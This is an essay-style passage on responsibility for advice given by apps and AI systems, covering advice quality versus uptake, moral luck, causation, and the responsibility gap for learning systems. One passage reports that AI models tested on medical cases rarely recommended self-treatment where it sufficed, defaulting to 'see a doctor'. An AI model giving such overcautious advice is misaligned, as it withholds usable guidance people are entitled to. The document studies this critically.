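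A definition of quality that includes everything that leads to better results would also include flattery and easier targets, making quality hard to distinguish from uptake. Considering committed users helps separate the two, because persuasion does nothing for people who would follow the strict plan anyway, but a vague instruction or a missing question still harms them. Something can reasonably count as quality if it helps a person who is already trying to follow the advice, and as uptake if it only makes people more willing to try. Reminders are a borderline case because they help users who forget but also put pressure on users who have decided not to run.

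Designers cannot check usability by testing a model's knowledge alone. Bean and colleagues compared their results with the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario. Testing with simulated patients, played by another language model, did not help much either. They identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people, and their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

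### Newer models

Bean and colleagues tested three models between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether real users would benefit. The follow-up work from 2026 mostly tests models without human users, so it provides more evidence about the models' answers than about what people do with them.

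In a much-discussed study described in AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, and compared its 960 responses with doctors' judgements of urgency. It underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) challenges the interpretation of that figure. It reports tests of five leading models on 17 scenarios, in which accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with messages written as a patient might write them than with the original study's rigid format. Forcing a model to choose between A, B, C and D was a major cause of failure in some cases. The form of a conversation can therefore change the advice as well as how well people understand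 it.

Other tests found the opposite fault, too much caution. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports a study by Marvin Kopka and colleagues that included 13 cases in which self-treatment was enough. There was no case that every model got right in every run, and only a few models, including GPT-5, ever recommended self-treatment. Clarity cannot make up for a bad recommendation. "See a doctor" is clear and usable, but it is poor advice for someone with a harmless cold.

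There is some evidence that a newer system can get the necessary information from patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a clinic study in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or supplemented up to six. The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group and was funded by Google's parent company. It also addresses only the first of the two losses that Bean and colleagues measured, which is in what patients tell the model, and not whether patients make better decisions afterwards. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes a more direct test, which would compare the self-diagnoses of lay people using the language model DeepSeek with those of people using a search engine.

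Making advice both accurate and clear may be difficult. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated language models' answers to medical questions written in the style of patients. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the lay people rated all of them favourably. The finding is tentative with so few raters, but it suggests that a developer who relied on users' ratings could miss serious differences in medical accuracy.

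## The argument from control, premise by premise

In the 2020 experiment by Dove and colleagues, one participant chose the more effective investment plan because an app can control the quality of its advice but not who follows it. Written out in full, the reasoning takes five steps:

1. One is responsible only for what one controls.
2. The system controls what it advises.
3. The system does not control uptake.
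4. So the system is responsible for its advice and not for uptake.
5. So the system should give the advice that works best for those who follow it.

The participant's sentence contains steps 2 and 3 and something close to step 5. The other steps are a fair reconstruction, because a lack of control would affect what is ethical only if responsibility depended on control.

"The system" could mean the algorithm or the people who build and run it. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze describes the common view that people are responsible for something only if they controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing. Goetze is confident that no existing computer system has the right kind of control and knowledge. If that is correct, the argument must be about the people who build and run the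 system.

Step 2 is less certain than it looks. The developers of the exercise app wrote both plans, but the developers of a language model that composes a new plan for each user don't choose its words and may be unable to predict them. They control only how they train and test the model, and whether they release it. Goetze thinks such developers still have duties, much as parents do when their child breaks something. They should explain the system's decisions, apologise for its mistakes and fix them, and replace a system that nobody can explain. These duties do not depend on having controlled what happened, so step 1 is more plausible as a claim about blame than about every kind of responsibility.

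Even for a fixed plan, step 4 doesn't follow from the earlier steps alone. If people are responsible *only* for what they control, control is necessary for responsibility, but it may not be enough. Ruth's neighbour controls whether she writes Ruth a training plan, but has no duty to write one. The app's developers are responsible for their plan because they have undertaken to advise people, which gives them the task of doing it well. The argument needs this extra premise, which few people would dispute.

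The other half of step 4 is that the developers are not responsible for uptake. This could mean that they have no duty to get people to follow the plan, or that they are not to blame when people don't follow it. The developers might have a duty to encourage users and still be blameless when most of them stay at home.

### The control principle and moral luck

Philosophers call step 1 the control principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) formulates it as the claim that we can be morally judged for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under our control. Two people should therefore not be judged differently if they differ only in ways that neither controls. If two companies offer the same strict plan in two cities, and a wet spring keeps one city's users indoors, it would be unfair to think worse of that city's company.

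The principle conflicts with many ordinary judgements, even though it seems obvious in such cases. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child does, he has little to reproach himself for. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he does not control where children run. Nagel calls it "moral luck" when we still judge someone for something even though a significant aspect of it depends on factors beyond their control.

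Besides luck in results, Nagel identifies luck in people's circumstances, in their character and abilities, and in the earlier causes of their choices. These other kinds of luck are a problem for anyone who uses the control principle to excuse developers from responsibility for uptake. Developers did not choose their talent for design, and they may have had little say in the data available to them. If lacking control over contributing factors always removes responsibility, the developers are not responsible for the plan's quality either. Nagel thinks that the principle, applied consistently, shrinks the area of genuine agency "to an extensionless point".

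The argument therefore needs a restricted principle, which excuses people from the results of their choices but not from the choices themselves. Whether that restriction is justified is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument against it by Robert Hartman, who imagines three people who each intend to commit a murder. One sneezes and never pulls the trigger, one fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and one hits the target. Hartman thinks the person who sneezed is less blameworthy than the one who fired and missed, although only luck separates them. If luck can reduce blame in that case, he argues, it can also make the one who missed less blameworthy than the one who killed. A critic can reject Hartman's starting point by replying that all three are equally blameworthy.

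Other philosophers accept that responsibility extends beyond control. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "moral luck", discussed a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander would not feel, and perhaps to want to compensate the family. Susan Wolf describes a virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions even when one is not to blame for them. Margaret Urban Walker argues that dependable people accept responsibilities that "outrun control", since we cannot control what our friends will need from us. Similarly, a developer whose sound plan left a user with a damaged knee might owe that user a reply and some help, even if nobody was at fault for the injury.

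None of this shows that developers are to blame when users ignore good advice. Nagel observes that blame for negligence seems to correspond to the degree of fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. On that pattern, moral luck makes a difference only when developers were careless. Those who worked carefully have no fault to multiply, so they are blameless however few users get fit.

Outcomes also appear to influence blame partly because people infer negligence from them. In experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, participants who compared two people whose actions differed only in outcome tended to blame them equally. Participants who saw only one of the cases assigned more blame when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they judged that person more negligent. Someone who learned only how few of the app's users got fit might likewise conclude that the plan was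 careless, when most of them had not followed it.

### Foreseeable results and the risks people take

People often answer for results that they could foresee but did not control. Nagel's example is someone who leaves a baby in a bath with the water running. That person does not control whether the baby drowns, but saying so would be no defence. Developers can foresee uptake quite accurately if they have records of earlier users. If they know that 80 of the next 100 people will ignore the strict plan, their lack of control over this seems a weak excuse.

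Defenders of the control principle reply that responsibility attaches to the risk someone takes, which they control, and not to the result. The person who left the bath running is equally to blame for taking a terrible risk whether or not the baby survives. David Enoch supports this with the example of a basketball coach who must decide who takes the last shot of a tied game. Whether she chose well depends on the probabilities available to her, not on whether the ball goes in. Michael Zimmerman adds that someone whose risk turns out badly is responsible for *more things*, such as a death, without being *more* blameworthy.

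Nagel finds this reply rational but incomplete. He thinks we can judge a decision by what was knowable at the time, but that another kind of judgement has to wait for the outcome. The leaders of the failed Decembrist revolt in Russia in 1825 bore some responsibility for the punishment of the soldiers who followed them. If the revolt had succeeded, the leaders would have been heroes. Michael Otsuka takes a position in between, arguing that a bad result can increase a person's blame, but only if that person could have avoided all blame by declining the risk.

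The reply about risk saves the control principle from the bath example. But it creates a problem for the rest of the argument, because the probabilities by which we judge a decision include the probability that people will follow the advice. The exercise app's developers know how many people will follow each plan and how often it works for those who do. If we judge their decision by the information they had, we need a reason to count how often a plan works but ignore how many people will follow it. A coach who gave the last shot to her most accurate player, without considering whether the defenders would let him near the ball, would not have decided well.

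Efficacy and uptake are also more alike than the argument implies. The developers do not control whether five runs a week will make Ruth fit, which depends on her heart, her knees and how well she sleeps. They control the content of the plan, and the 80% efficacy and 20% adoption rate are both estimates of what will happen once they offer it. If developers can be responsible for efficacy without fully controlling it, a lack of full control cannot be what excuses them from responsibility for uptake. The important difference may be that Ruth decides whether to run but does not decide how her body responds, though that difference concerns her choice rather than the developers' control.

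### Control and influence

Developers do not control whether Ruth follows the plan, but they influence it through the plan's difficulty and wording. The encyclopedia's version of the control principle treats responsibility as a matter of degree, so developers can be partly responsible for whether she follows it.

By replacing the strict plan with the easy one, the developers triple the adoption rate without settling any particular user's decision. Similarly, a shopkeeper cannot make anyone buy an umbrella but knows that moving the umbrellas next to the door will triple sales. The developers do not control what Ruth does, but it is misleading to say that the adoption rate has nothing to do with them.

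*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) expresses the same distinction formally. An algorithm that carries out its own choices can pick the best one, but the designer of an algorithm that only recommends also has to allow for how people respond. The model describes each person by the decision they would make without a recommendation and by how they comply with one. An algorithm that suits people who comply may suit others badly, so the researchers ran an experiment with algorithms based on different assumptions about compliance. They randomly varied which algorithm people received, and each participant made 25 hiring decisions.

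*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much redesigning a recommendation system can change what people do. It reports a large field experiment with the French public employment service, which recommends vacancies to job seekers. The researchers began with two systems. One matched vacancies to people's stated criteria, such as occupation, distance and pay, and the other predicted who would be hired. Their rankings rarely matched. On average, the vacancy ranked first for predicted hiring was 2,027th on stated criteria.

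In a first experiment with 18,947 job seekers, those who received a mixture of the two rankings clicked on about 15% more vacancies than those who received the ranking based on stated criteria. The researchers then built new systems that also learned from past applications. In June 2023 they randomly assigned 30,973 job seekers to one of six systems, each of which produced a list of ten vacancies. People assigned to the two most successful new systems applied for about twice as many of the recommended jobs as people assigned to the system based on stated criteria.

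Even so, people applied for fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw, so the designers were far from controlling uptake. The extra applications did not clearly lead to more jobs. The system based on stated criteria led to 0.42 hires per thousand recommendations, too few for the experiment to detect most differences. One mixed system had about three times that rate, but the evidence for the difference was weak.

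The French researchers changed which jobs they recommended, so their result concerns the content of advice, not its presentation. Sun and colleagues also changed the content in their experiment in Alibaba's warehouses. They distinguish two reasons why workers override packing instructions. Sometimes workers know something the algorithm does not and have a better solution. Sometimes they dislike the instruction or cannot carry it out precisely. A designer who sees only that workers departed from the instruction cannot tell which reason applied.

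The evidence on presentation is more mixed. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbot use over several sessions, participants using either of two personalised versions reported moderately lower uptake of the chatbot's advice at the first session than those using the ordinary version (by about 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations). Uptake then rose over the sessions in every group, and one of the personalised versions caught up with the ordinary one. In the British trial of GPT-4o, by contrast, slightly more people said they had followed personalised advice. Explanations can also have less effect than hoped, as the written rationale did in the South Korean pension experiment. Timing presumably matters too, since a reminder to run is easier to act on after work than during a meeting.

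These results show that developers can influence whether users follow advice but cannot easily predict the effect of a change, which matters if responsibility requires knowledge as well as control. A developer who adds personalisation in good faith and finds that fewer people follow the advice has made an understandable mistake, but has less of an excuse for leaving the personalisation unchanged after seeing the records.

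The meaning of control is open to dispute. Hales (2019), in *Moral Luck and Control*, argues that examining what it is to have or lack control leaves room for counterexamples to the usual pattern of moral luck cases. In his view, either moral luck does not exist or philosophers have badly misunderstood it. The argument about advice has a simpler problem that does not depend on this dispute, which is that step 3 leaves out the influence developers plainly have, to some degree, on whether users follow advice.

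### Why people did not follow a better tip

People may fail to follow advice because they reject it or because they cannot work out how to use it. *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* (Lee and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies both problems in a computer game about running a kitchen. Players assign chopping, cooking and plating to virtual workers who work at different speeds, and try to complete four burger orders in as few steps as possible. The chef, the fastest worker, leaves after two rounds. For the remaining four, players have only a sous-chef and a server who is slow at cooking.

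In an earlier study, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri gave 1,011 players either no tip or one of three tips for these last rounds. An algorithm that had analysed previous games produced the tip "Server should cook twice". Previous players most often recommended "Server should cook once". Between 24% and 48% of players followed the algorithm's tip, while 83% to 88% followed the human one, so the algorithm's tip was goal-directed advice and the human tip was adoption-directed. Yet 19% of those who received the algorithm's tip found the best solution in the final round, against fewer than 1% in every other group. Measured by the number of best solutions, the tip that fewer players followed did more good in total as well as for its followers.

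Lee and Sinchaisri read the comments of the 247 players who received the algorithm's tip. Many found the tip counterintuitive because it gave more cooking to a slow cook. Others wanted to use it but could not fit it into a strategy, or gave up after trying it once and doing worse. A few did not understand it, and one asked, "Does chopping count as cooking?" Another player lost count of how often the server had cooked, and one disliked experimenting because a slow round might cost them a bonus.

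In a follow-up with 60 new players, the researchers asked before each of the four rounds whether the player intended to follow the tip. From the second of those rounds onwards, players were less likely to intend to follow it if they found it counterintuitive or hard to implement, or associated it with bad results. But intention predicted behaviour poorly. In the first two rounds, players who intended to follow the tip were not significantly more likely to do so than the others, and in the last two the correlation between intention and behaviour was only about 0.3.

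This matters for step 3, because a user may not follow the advice for two different reasons. One player may understand the tip and decide against it, while another may intend to follow it but lose count because of a defect the designers could have fixed, for instance with a counter on the screen. The designers are still responsible for the second kind of failure, even though they cannot control people's choices, because usability is part of the advice's quality.

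Rejected tips could also help. Some players ignored the tip at first, struggled, and came back to it. One took 38 steps in each of two rounds when the server cooked once, then 34, the best possible result, in each of two rounds when the server cooked twice. In the follow-up, 47% of the players who had initially thought the tip flawed and did not intend to use it still agreed that it had shown them new ideas.

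The evidence for this benefit is modest. The follow-up was small and its figure relied on players' own reports. The clearest successes among the comments are people who eventually followed the tip, so they are better described as late followers than as people who benefited without following it. Still, a record of who followed the advice in the first week would not include them. A runner who dismisses the strict plan in March may remember it in June, when running twice a week no longer makes her fitter.

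Lee and Sinchaisri also question whether the algorithm's tip was the best one to give. Players had to have the server cook twice to finish in 34 steps, but some who did so took around 40. They could finish in 35 steps with the server cooking only once. If that solution is easier to find, a tip to have the server cook once might be more valuable in the short term. The best advice may therefore depend on how well people can carry it out.

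### Why control cannot choose between the plans

Even if steps 1 to 4 are all true, and the developers of the exercise app are responsible for their advice and not at all for uptake, it does not follow that they should offer the strict plan. The easy plan is also advice, and the developers control its content just as fully. They can choose its two weekly sessions carefully, test them and accept complete responsibility for them. Their control over the advice is therefore no reason to prefer the strict plan to the easy one.

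Getting from step 4 to step 5 requires the premise that the quality of advice is its efficacy for those who follow it. Developers who are responsible for quality in that sense should offer the strict plan. But quality can also mean the result that advice will probably have for the person who receives it. In that sense, the easy plan is slightly better for Ruth, and the same four steps lead to that plan instead. Which plan the argument supports therefore depends entirely on the premise about quality, and not on control.

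A promise could support that premise. Suppose the app advertises "the plan most likely to get you running for half an hour, if you stick to it". Users who sign up on those terms are entitled to the strict plan, and the developers cannot swap it for the easy one just because many people will not stick to it. This entitlement depends on the words "if you stick to it". A promise to "get as many people running as possible" would commit the developers to something closer to the easy plan, and a promise only to "help you get fit" would not settle which plan they should offer.

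If the promise is vague, users' reasonable expectations may determine what it means. In the experiment by Dove and colleagues, the "users" preferred goal-directed advice. This is some evidence that people take an advice app to be offering what works best if followed, although the participants were choosing between two screens, not interpreting a promise.

A second support is the claim of the committed user, who is willing to do everything the better plan requires. If she gets the easy plan, she could complain that her chance of success fell from 80% to 30% because of what the developers expected other people to do.

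The easy plan's other followers can also make a claim, since some of them succeed with it and none would succeed with the strict plan. But if the app offered the strict plan, they would be free to follow it and would decline, whereas a committed user who is shown only the easy plan cannot choose the better one. If developers owe each user a good *opportunity*, the strict plan seems to give all 100 users a better one.

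This is the best case for equating quality with efficacy, but it has two weaknesses. The 80% figure comes from people who chose to follow the strict plan and may have been younger, fitter or less busy than the rest, so it does not show that the plan would work for 80% of the others if they tried it. Some of the others may also be unable to try it. A nurse who works nights and looks after two children, for example, may have no real opportunity to do five sessions a week. The committed user's complaint is strongest against developers who assume that people will not make an effort, and weaker against those who know that many of their users cannot follow the plan.

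### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The remark about control can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak one is that many users ignoring the advice is no excuse for it being poor. The strong one is that the number of users likely to follow the advice is irrelevant to what developers should advise.

The weak conclusion is sound. Suppose the strict plan contains a mistake that makes beginners run much too far in the first week, and five of its 20 followers injure themselves. The developers cannot excuse this by pointing out that the other 80 users ignored the plan. Their task was to advise well, and people who trusted them were hurt. The conclusion holds whether blame depends on the risk they took or partly on the resulting injuries, so it does not require solving the problem of moral luck. It needs only the premise that people who offer advice have a duty to do it carefully,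 so it does not depend on the control principle either.

Uptake can still affect what the developers fix first. If they find equally dangerous mistakes in the strict plan and the easy plan, they should probably correct the easy plan first, because three times as many people are following it. But they must still correct the strict plan. High uptake doesn't excuse poor advice either. More than four fifths of the players in the kitchen game followed the human tip, and almost none of them found the best solution.

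However, the weak conclusion only rules out carelessness. Both the strict plan and the easy plan could be carefully designed, so a developer who accepts the conclusion still has to decide which one to offer.

The strong conclusion is false in its general form, so it does not settle that decision. Low uptake can be a sign that advice is wrong, as Google's detour around the gate in Nottingham was, or unclear, as the tip was to some players of the kitchen game. A developer who treated uptake as irrelevant would ignore this information and give worse advice, even if judged only by how well the advice works for those who follow it.

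The model that Bied and colleagues use for job recommendations makes uptake part of the calculation. It values a recommended vacancy by multiplying three quantities:

value = chance of being hired after applying × chance of applying × average gain from the job for those who apply

Suppose a job seeker has a 1% chance of applying for a baker's job and a 2% chance of getting it if she applies. For a warehouse job, the chances are 0.2% and 6%. If the average gain is the same, the baker's job scores 0.0002 and the warehouse job 0.00012. The model recommends the baker's job, although an application to the warehouse is three times as likely to succeed.

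The example counts against the strong conclusion, but it does not show that developers should generally prefer advice that people will follow. In the model, job seekers know their chances and apply whenever a job seems worth the trouble, so a low chance of applying means they probably do not want the job much. Ruth, by contrast, may agree that the strict plan would be well worth the effort and still not manage to follow it. Her low uptake then reveals little about the plan's value to her. Bied and colleagues also warn against ranking jobs by predicted applications alone, because an application shows someone thought a job worth trying for, but not how likely they were to get it or how much they would gain.

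Grand-Clément and Pauphilet reject the strong conclusion more directly. They recommend adjusting advice to the expected level of adherence, to improve the joint results of the person and the algorithm rather than to increase adherence for its own sake. They criticise earlier work for assuming that people will follow advice perfectly once it is simple or easy to interpret. If people will carry out only part of a plan, the algorithm should not maximise how well the plan would work if followed perfectly.

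A narrower version of the strong conclusion can survive these objections. Suppose the developers have checked that the strict plan is clear and sound, that users could follow it if they chose, and that those who decline it prefer an easier life. Suppose also that the app has promised the plan most likely to work for people who stick to it. Then the number of users who will decline the strict plan is no reason to give a committed user a worse one. But this conclusion depends on the promise and the committed user's claim. A developer who had made no such promise could accept the whole argument from control and still offer the easy plan.

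## Who answers for the outcome when the user decides

Suppose Ruth follows the faulty version of the strict plan, which makes beginners run much too far in the first week, and injures her knee. The developers wrote the plan, but they might argue that Ruth is responsible for the injury because she freely decided to run. This defence does not need the control principle, because developers who admit that they influenced Ruth a great deal can still maintain that responsibility for an outcome passes to the last person who chose freely.

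### Choices that break the link

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré worked out the best-known version of this idea in their book *Causation in the Law*. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) sets out and criticises their account. A house fire needs oxygen as well as an arsonist, but we call only the arsonist's act a cause. Roughly, Hart and Honoré hold that a necessary condition of some harm is a cause of it if it is a voluntary act or something abnormal, and if no later act or coincidence of the right kind stops it from counting as a cause. In one of their examples, A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, and just as the flames are dying, B deliberately pours petrol on them. B caused the resulting forest fire and A did not, although there would have been no fire without A.

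Unlike B, who meant to feed the fire, Ruth did not mean to hurt her knee. Honoré's *Causation in the law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the later act that breaks the causal link as either abnormal or designed to bring the outcome about. Ruth's run was not abnormal, because a running plan is meant for running, and it was not designed to injure her, because she was trying to get fit. So by Hart and Honoré's test, her choice does not break the causal link between the developers and her injury.

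The test does protect developers from responsibility when a user rejects sound advice. If Ruth reads a good plan and decides not to follow it, her decision explains why she is no fitter. It also protects them in most cases of deliberate misuse, such as when a burglar uses a route planner to find a house. However, Hart and Honoré make an exception for opportunities that people commonly exploit. Lipton's example is a car left unlocked overnight in New York City, where the owner's carelessness is still a cause of the loss even though the thief chose to steal. A diet app that accepts any calorie target, however low, gives people with eating disorders such an opportunity, and its developers could not dismiss the result as the users' own doing.

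Honoré defends the limit on responsibility partly by describing what would happen without it. A student who passed an exam would have to share the credit equally with the parents, teachers and doctor who made it possible, and would lose some sense that the achievement was her own. The same would be true of a runner who succeeded with the help of an app. But a success can be mainly one person's without being hers alone, and a teacher who taught the wrong syllabus could not use this argument to escape blame for the class's results.

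Critics doubt that looking for a broken link is the right way to allocate responsibility. Honoré reports the objection that ideas such as "abnormal" are too vague for hard cases. If a careless driver injures a pedestrian and a hospital then treats the injury wrongly, it might be better to ask who should bear the risk of bad treatment than whether the treatment was abnormal. Hart and Honoré also discuss a case in which someone negligently left a lift shaft open and a boy pretending to be the lift operator invited a man to step into it. Their rule implies that the open shaft did not cause the man's injuries. Lipton thinks we would certainly blame the boy but might still call the open shaft a cause. He argues that the difference between causes and mere conditions has much to do with whether something made the outcome more likely. The plan's mistake made a knee injury more likely, whoever made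 the final decision.

Hart and Honoré thought advisers can still bear some responsibility. Honoré lists advising and encouraging, along with coercing and deceiving, among the kinds of influence for which the law often holds people responsible. We would naturally say that someone who threatened Ruth or lied to her caused her to run. Honest advice is a weaker influence, and it is often hard to show that it made the difference, because people act for several reasons at once. Ruth may have wanted to run anyway after watching a marathon. An inducement goes further by adding a reason to act. If the app refunds part of her subscription for each completed week, the developers have given her another reason to run on a sore knee.

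### Acting on reasons and acting on trust

The argument for holding the user responsible is strongest in an ideal case David Archard describes, in which the person advised acts solely on the reasons given. Suppose the app explains why five runs a week build endurance faster than two, and Ruth considers this, agrees and starts running. The decision is then as much hers as if she had thought of the reasons herself. The developers are still responsible for the truth of what they told her. If they made a false claim about how much running a beginner's joints can take, Ruth may have reasoned well and still hurt herself because of it.

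People may also be further from the ideal than they appear. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Each person first read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, either with or without an argument. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some people that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser. They analysed the answers of 1,269 people who had correctly identified both the adviser and the advice. The table shows the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

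| Adviser and form of advice | Advised in favour | Advised against |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |

The advice greatly influenced people's judgements, and including an argument made no detectable difference. People who followed the advice rated it more plausible when it came with an argument (4.31 against 3.49 out of 6 for ChatGPT), so they seem to have noticed the reasons without needing them. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a dilemma is distressing, that any advice offers an easy way out, and that people justify their judgement afterwards.

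People may still have had reasons for following the advice when it gave none. Everyone knew that five lives were at stake against one, so a bare recommendation could have prompted people to supply the argument themselves. A novice runner cannot supply an argument that depends on facts about joints she has never learned. The experiment also measured judgements about an imaginary case, not actions. Even so, developers who attach reasons to their advice cannot assume that users have weighed those reasons and taken over the responsibility.

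In *Moral advice and joint agency*, Eric Wiland starts from trust instead of reasons. He argues that an adviser and the person who takes the advice can act together, as a conductor and an orchestra do even though the conductor makes no sound. His main evidence is criminal law. If Homer orders Barney to rob a bar and Barney does it, most legal systems treat both as robbers. Many treat advising the same way. United States federal law, for example, punishes whoever "counsels" a crime as if that person had committed it. If Barney ignores the order, Homer is not guilty of robbery, though in some places he may be guilty of a lesser crime. Wiland thinks the best explanation is that the two rob the bar together, which cannot happen if Barney does not take part.

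The comparison is imperfect, because someone who counsels a robbery wants it to happen, while nobody at the exercise app wants Ruth to hurt her knee. At most, the developers and Ruth are training her together, and the injury is an unintended result. But their joint involvement is enough to make it odd for the developers to describe the injury as entirely her responsibility. Wiland remarks that people who give mistaken advice to someone who trusts them are "on the hook" for what follows.

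He restricts his conclusions to cases where the person acts soon after getting the advice and the adviser stays around to help. He is unsure about a grandfather who advises a child never to retire and dies before the advice becomes relevant. He also does not count it as full advice when someone mentions what they would do and adds "but do what you want", because the speaker is not inviting the hearer to rely on them. An app that tracks each of Ruth's runs and sets the next one fits his description much better than a training plan in a magazine, so its developers have a weaker claim that she was on her own.

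### Excuses for advisers

In *The Responsibility of Advisers*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2004) writes that Chinese emperors' ministers could reportedly expect to lose their feet or be pickled in brine when a decision went wrong. He observes that people now tend towards the opposite extreme and assume that government advisers have no responsibility for decisions made on their advice, unless they deceived the official or did something similar. Thompson criticises three claims that people use to absolve advisers, which concern causation, intention and the adviser's role. He argues that each treats a single feature of the relationship between adviser and official as the only test of responsibility, and that none works as it stands, though each could contribute something after substantial changes.

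The developers of the exercise app could offer versions of all three. They might say that Ruth's decision caused the injury, but the earlier discussion of Hart and Honoré makes that doubtful. They might say that they never intended any harm. That would clear them of malice, but they were still careless if they never checked the first week's distances. Intention still matters to how badly they acted. A company that knew the distances were dangerous and kept them to sell its knee supports would deserve far more blame.

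The excuse from role is that the developers' job was to advise and Ruth's was to decide. This describes the division of work fairly, and it explains why the developers need not intervene in person to stop her running. But the same division makes them responsible for getting the distances right. They cannot rely on their role to limit what they must do for Ruth without also accepting the duties it creates.

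Thompson writes only about government and suspects that any general theory would have to come from studying particular kinds of advising one by one. An especially important difference here is that Ruth may have only the app, while a minister usually has other advisers, a staff and some experience of the subject, so it is reasonable to expect the minister to question what she hears.

### Users who cannot check the advice

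Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher of computer ethics, argued in 1998 that some people who work with expert systems should not have to answer for the disasters that result. In this debate, expert systems are computers that give people information or advice for making decisions, for example in an airport control tower. Rooksby (2009) reconstructs and disputes his argument in *How to be a responsible slave*.

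Someone depends on an expert for knowledge if she has good reason to believe what the expert holds true but cannot assess it herself, as most of us depend on physicists for the theory of relativity. Van den Hoven describes a workplace where nobody can follow everything the computers are doing, the computers may contain errors, and the worker must decide quickly without outside help. She therefore cannot question the system as she might question a human expert. He calls a person in this position "epistemically enslaved" (*epistemic* means relating to knowledge). She does not know the grounds for what she accepts, so she cannot think for herself about what to do or justify her actions to others. He concludes that a person without those abilities lacks moral autonomy and is not responsible for a disaster that follows from the system's error.

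Rooksby first objects that dependence under pressure is too common to remove responsibility. She depends in much the same way on her mechanic, the makers of her power tools and even her glasses. If such dependence removed responsibility, people would be responsible for far less than we usually think.

Rooksby's second objection is to Van den Hoven's view that the trained worker has no choice but to believe the computer. She uses the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing something, which is feeling that it is true, and accepting it, which is deciding to treat it as true. A controller may see a plane heading for a runway that the computer lists as clear. The controller may still believe her eyes but accept the computer's information because it is usually more reliable than she is. If a crash follows, her defence is that it was rational to defer, not that the computer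 compelled her.

Rooksby also points out that a person who has to accept false information can still choose how to act on it. French police officers relied on a computer record that wrongly listed a car as stolen, and they shot and killed its driver. They may not have been responsible for believing that the car was stolen. But the record contained no instruction to shoot, and if they had less dangerous options, they are answerable for the shooting. Rooksby leaves open whether they are also to blame.

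Ruth depends on the app, since a novice cannot tell whether eight kilometres is too far for a first week. She is not under van den Hoven's kind of pressure, because she has days to ask a doctor or a friend who runs. A driver who hears "turn left now" at a busy junction is closer to it. On the first day Ruth had no reason to doubt the distance, so it is hard to see what she should answer for. By the third day her knee hurts. Like the controller, she now has evidence that the app lacks, and if she runs another eight kilometres she shares responsibility for the outcome. Her share is smaller if the app has told her that soreness is normal and that she should push through it.

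Van den Hoven wanted someone to remain responsible even when users depend on a system, so he gave users a duty to make sure in advance that they can do their work without causing harm. Rooksby accepts something like this for a person acting alone, who should, for example, check that the butcher is open before relying on him to feed the dog. She thinks it asks too much of an employee in an organisation. Even a system's designers cannot guarantee that it is free of errors, and an employee who hired an expert to inspect it could not assess the expert's work. The employee might also have to find out whether her own superiors had entered false information. Rooksby places these duties first on the organisation as a whole, which should share them out fairly and give staff time, training and a way to report problems.

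The same considerations apply to users of an app, although they are not its employees. It is reasonable to expect Ruth to enter her age correctly and mention her old knee injury, but not to audit the training plan. The equivalent of Rooksby's reporting channel would be a button for reporting pain to somebody who can change the plan.

### Developers, deployers and the responsibility gap

Even if Ruth is not responsible, or only partly so, that does not establish who is. Several organisations may be involved in what she calls "the app". One company may have trained a language model, another may have built a running coach on top of it, and her gym may offer the coach to its members. The two companies are developers, and the gym is a *deployer*, an organisation that puts a system into use.

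The economic analysis of law offers one way to divide responsibility among them. Honoré mentions Richard Posner's proposal to place it on whoever could have avoided the loss at the lowest cost. The company behind the running coach could have asked every new user about knee injuries with one extra question. Ruth would have had to pay a physiotherapist to learn as much, and the maker of the language model may not have known that anyone was using it to train runners. The gym knows its members and could notice if several of them began to limp. On this test, most of the responsibility for Ruth's knee falls on the company that designed the coach, but the answer would change if the language model had failed to follow clear instructions to keep the distances short.

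Andreas Matthias thinks that learning systems can create a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody can answer for the outcome. We hold designers and operators fully responsible for what a machine does when they could have predicted it. A system that learns may behave in ways that its designers did not write and cannot foresee or explain. The more it does this, the harder it is to hold them fully responsible for a particular result, and the machine is not a moral agent who could answer in their place. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, apply this argument to language models that people consult about their health, money and relationships. They consider the gap especially serious for advice because users experience the model as a counsellor who understands them, while responsibility is actually spread among designers, service providers, regulators and users.

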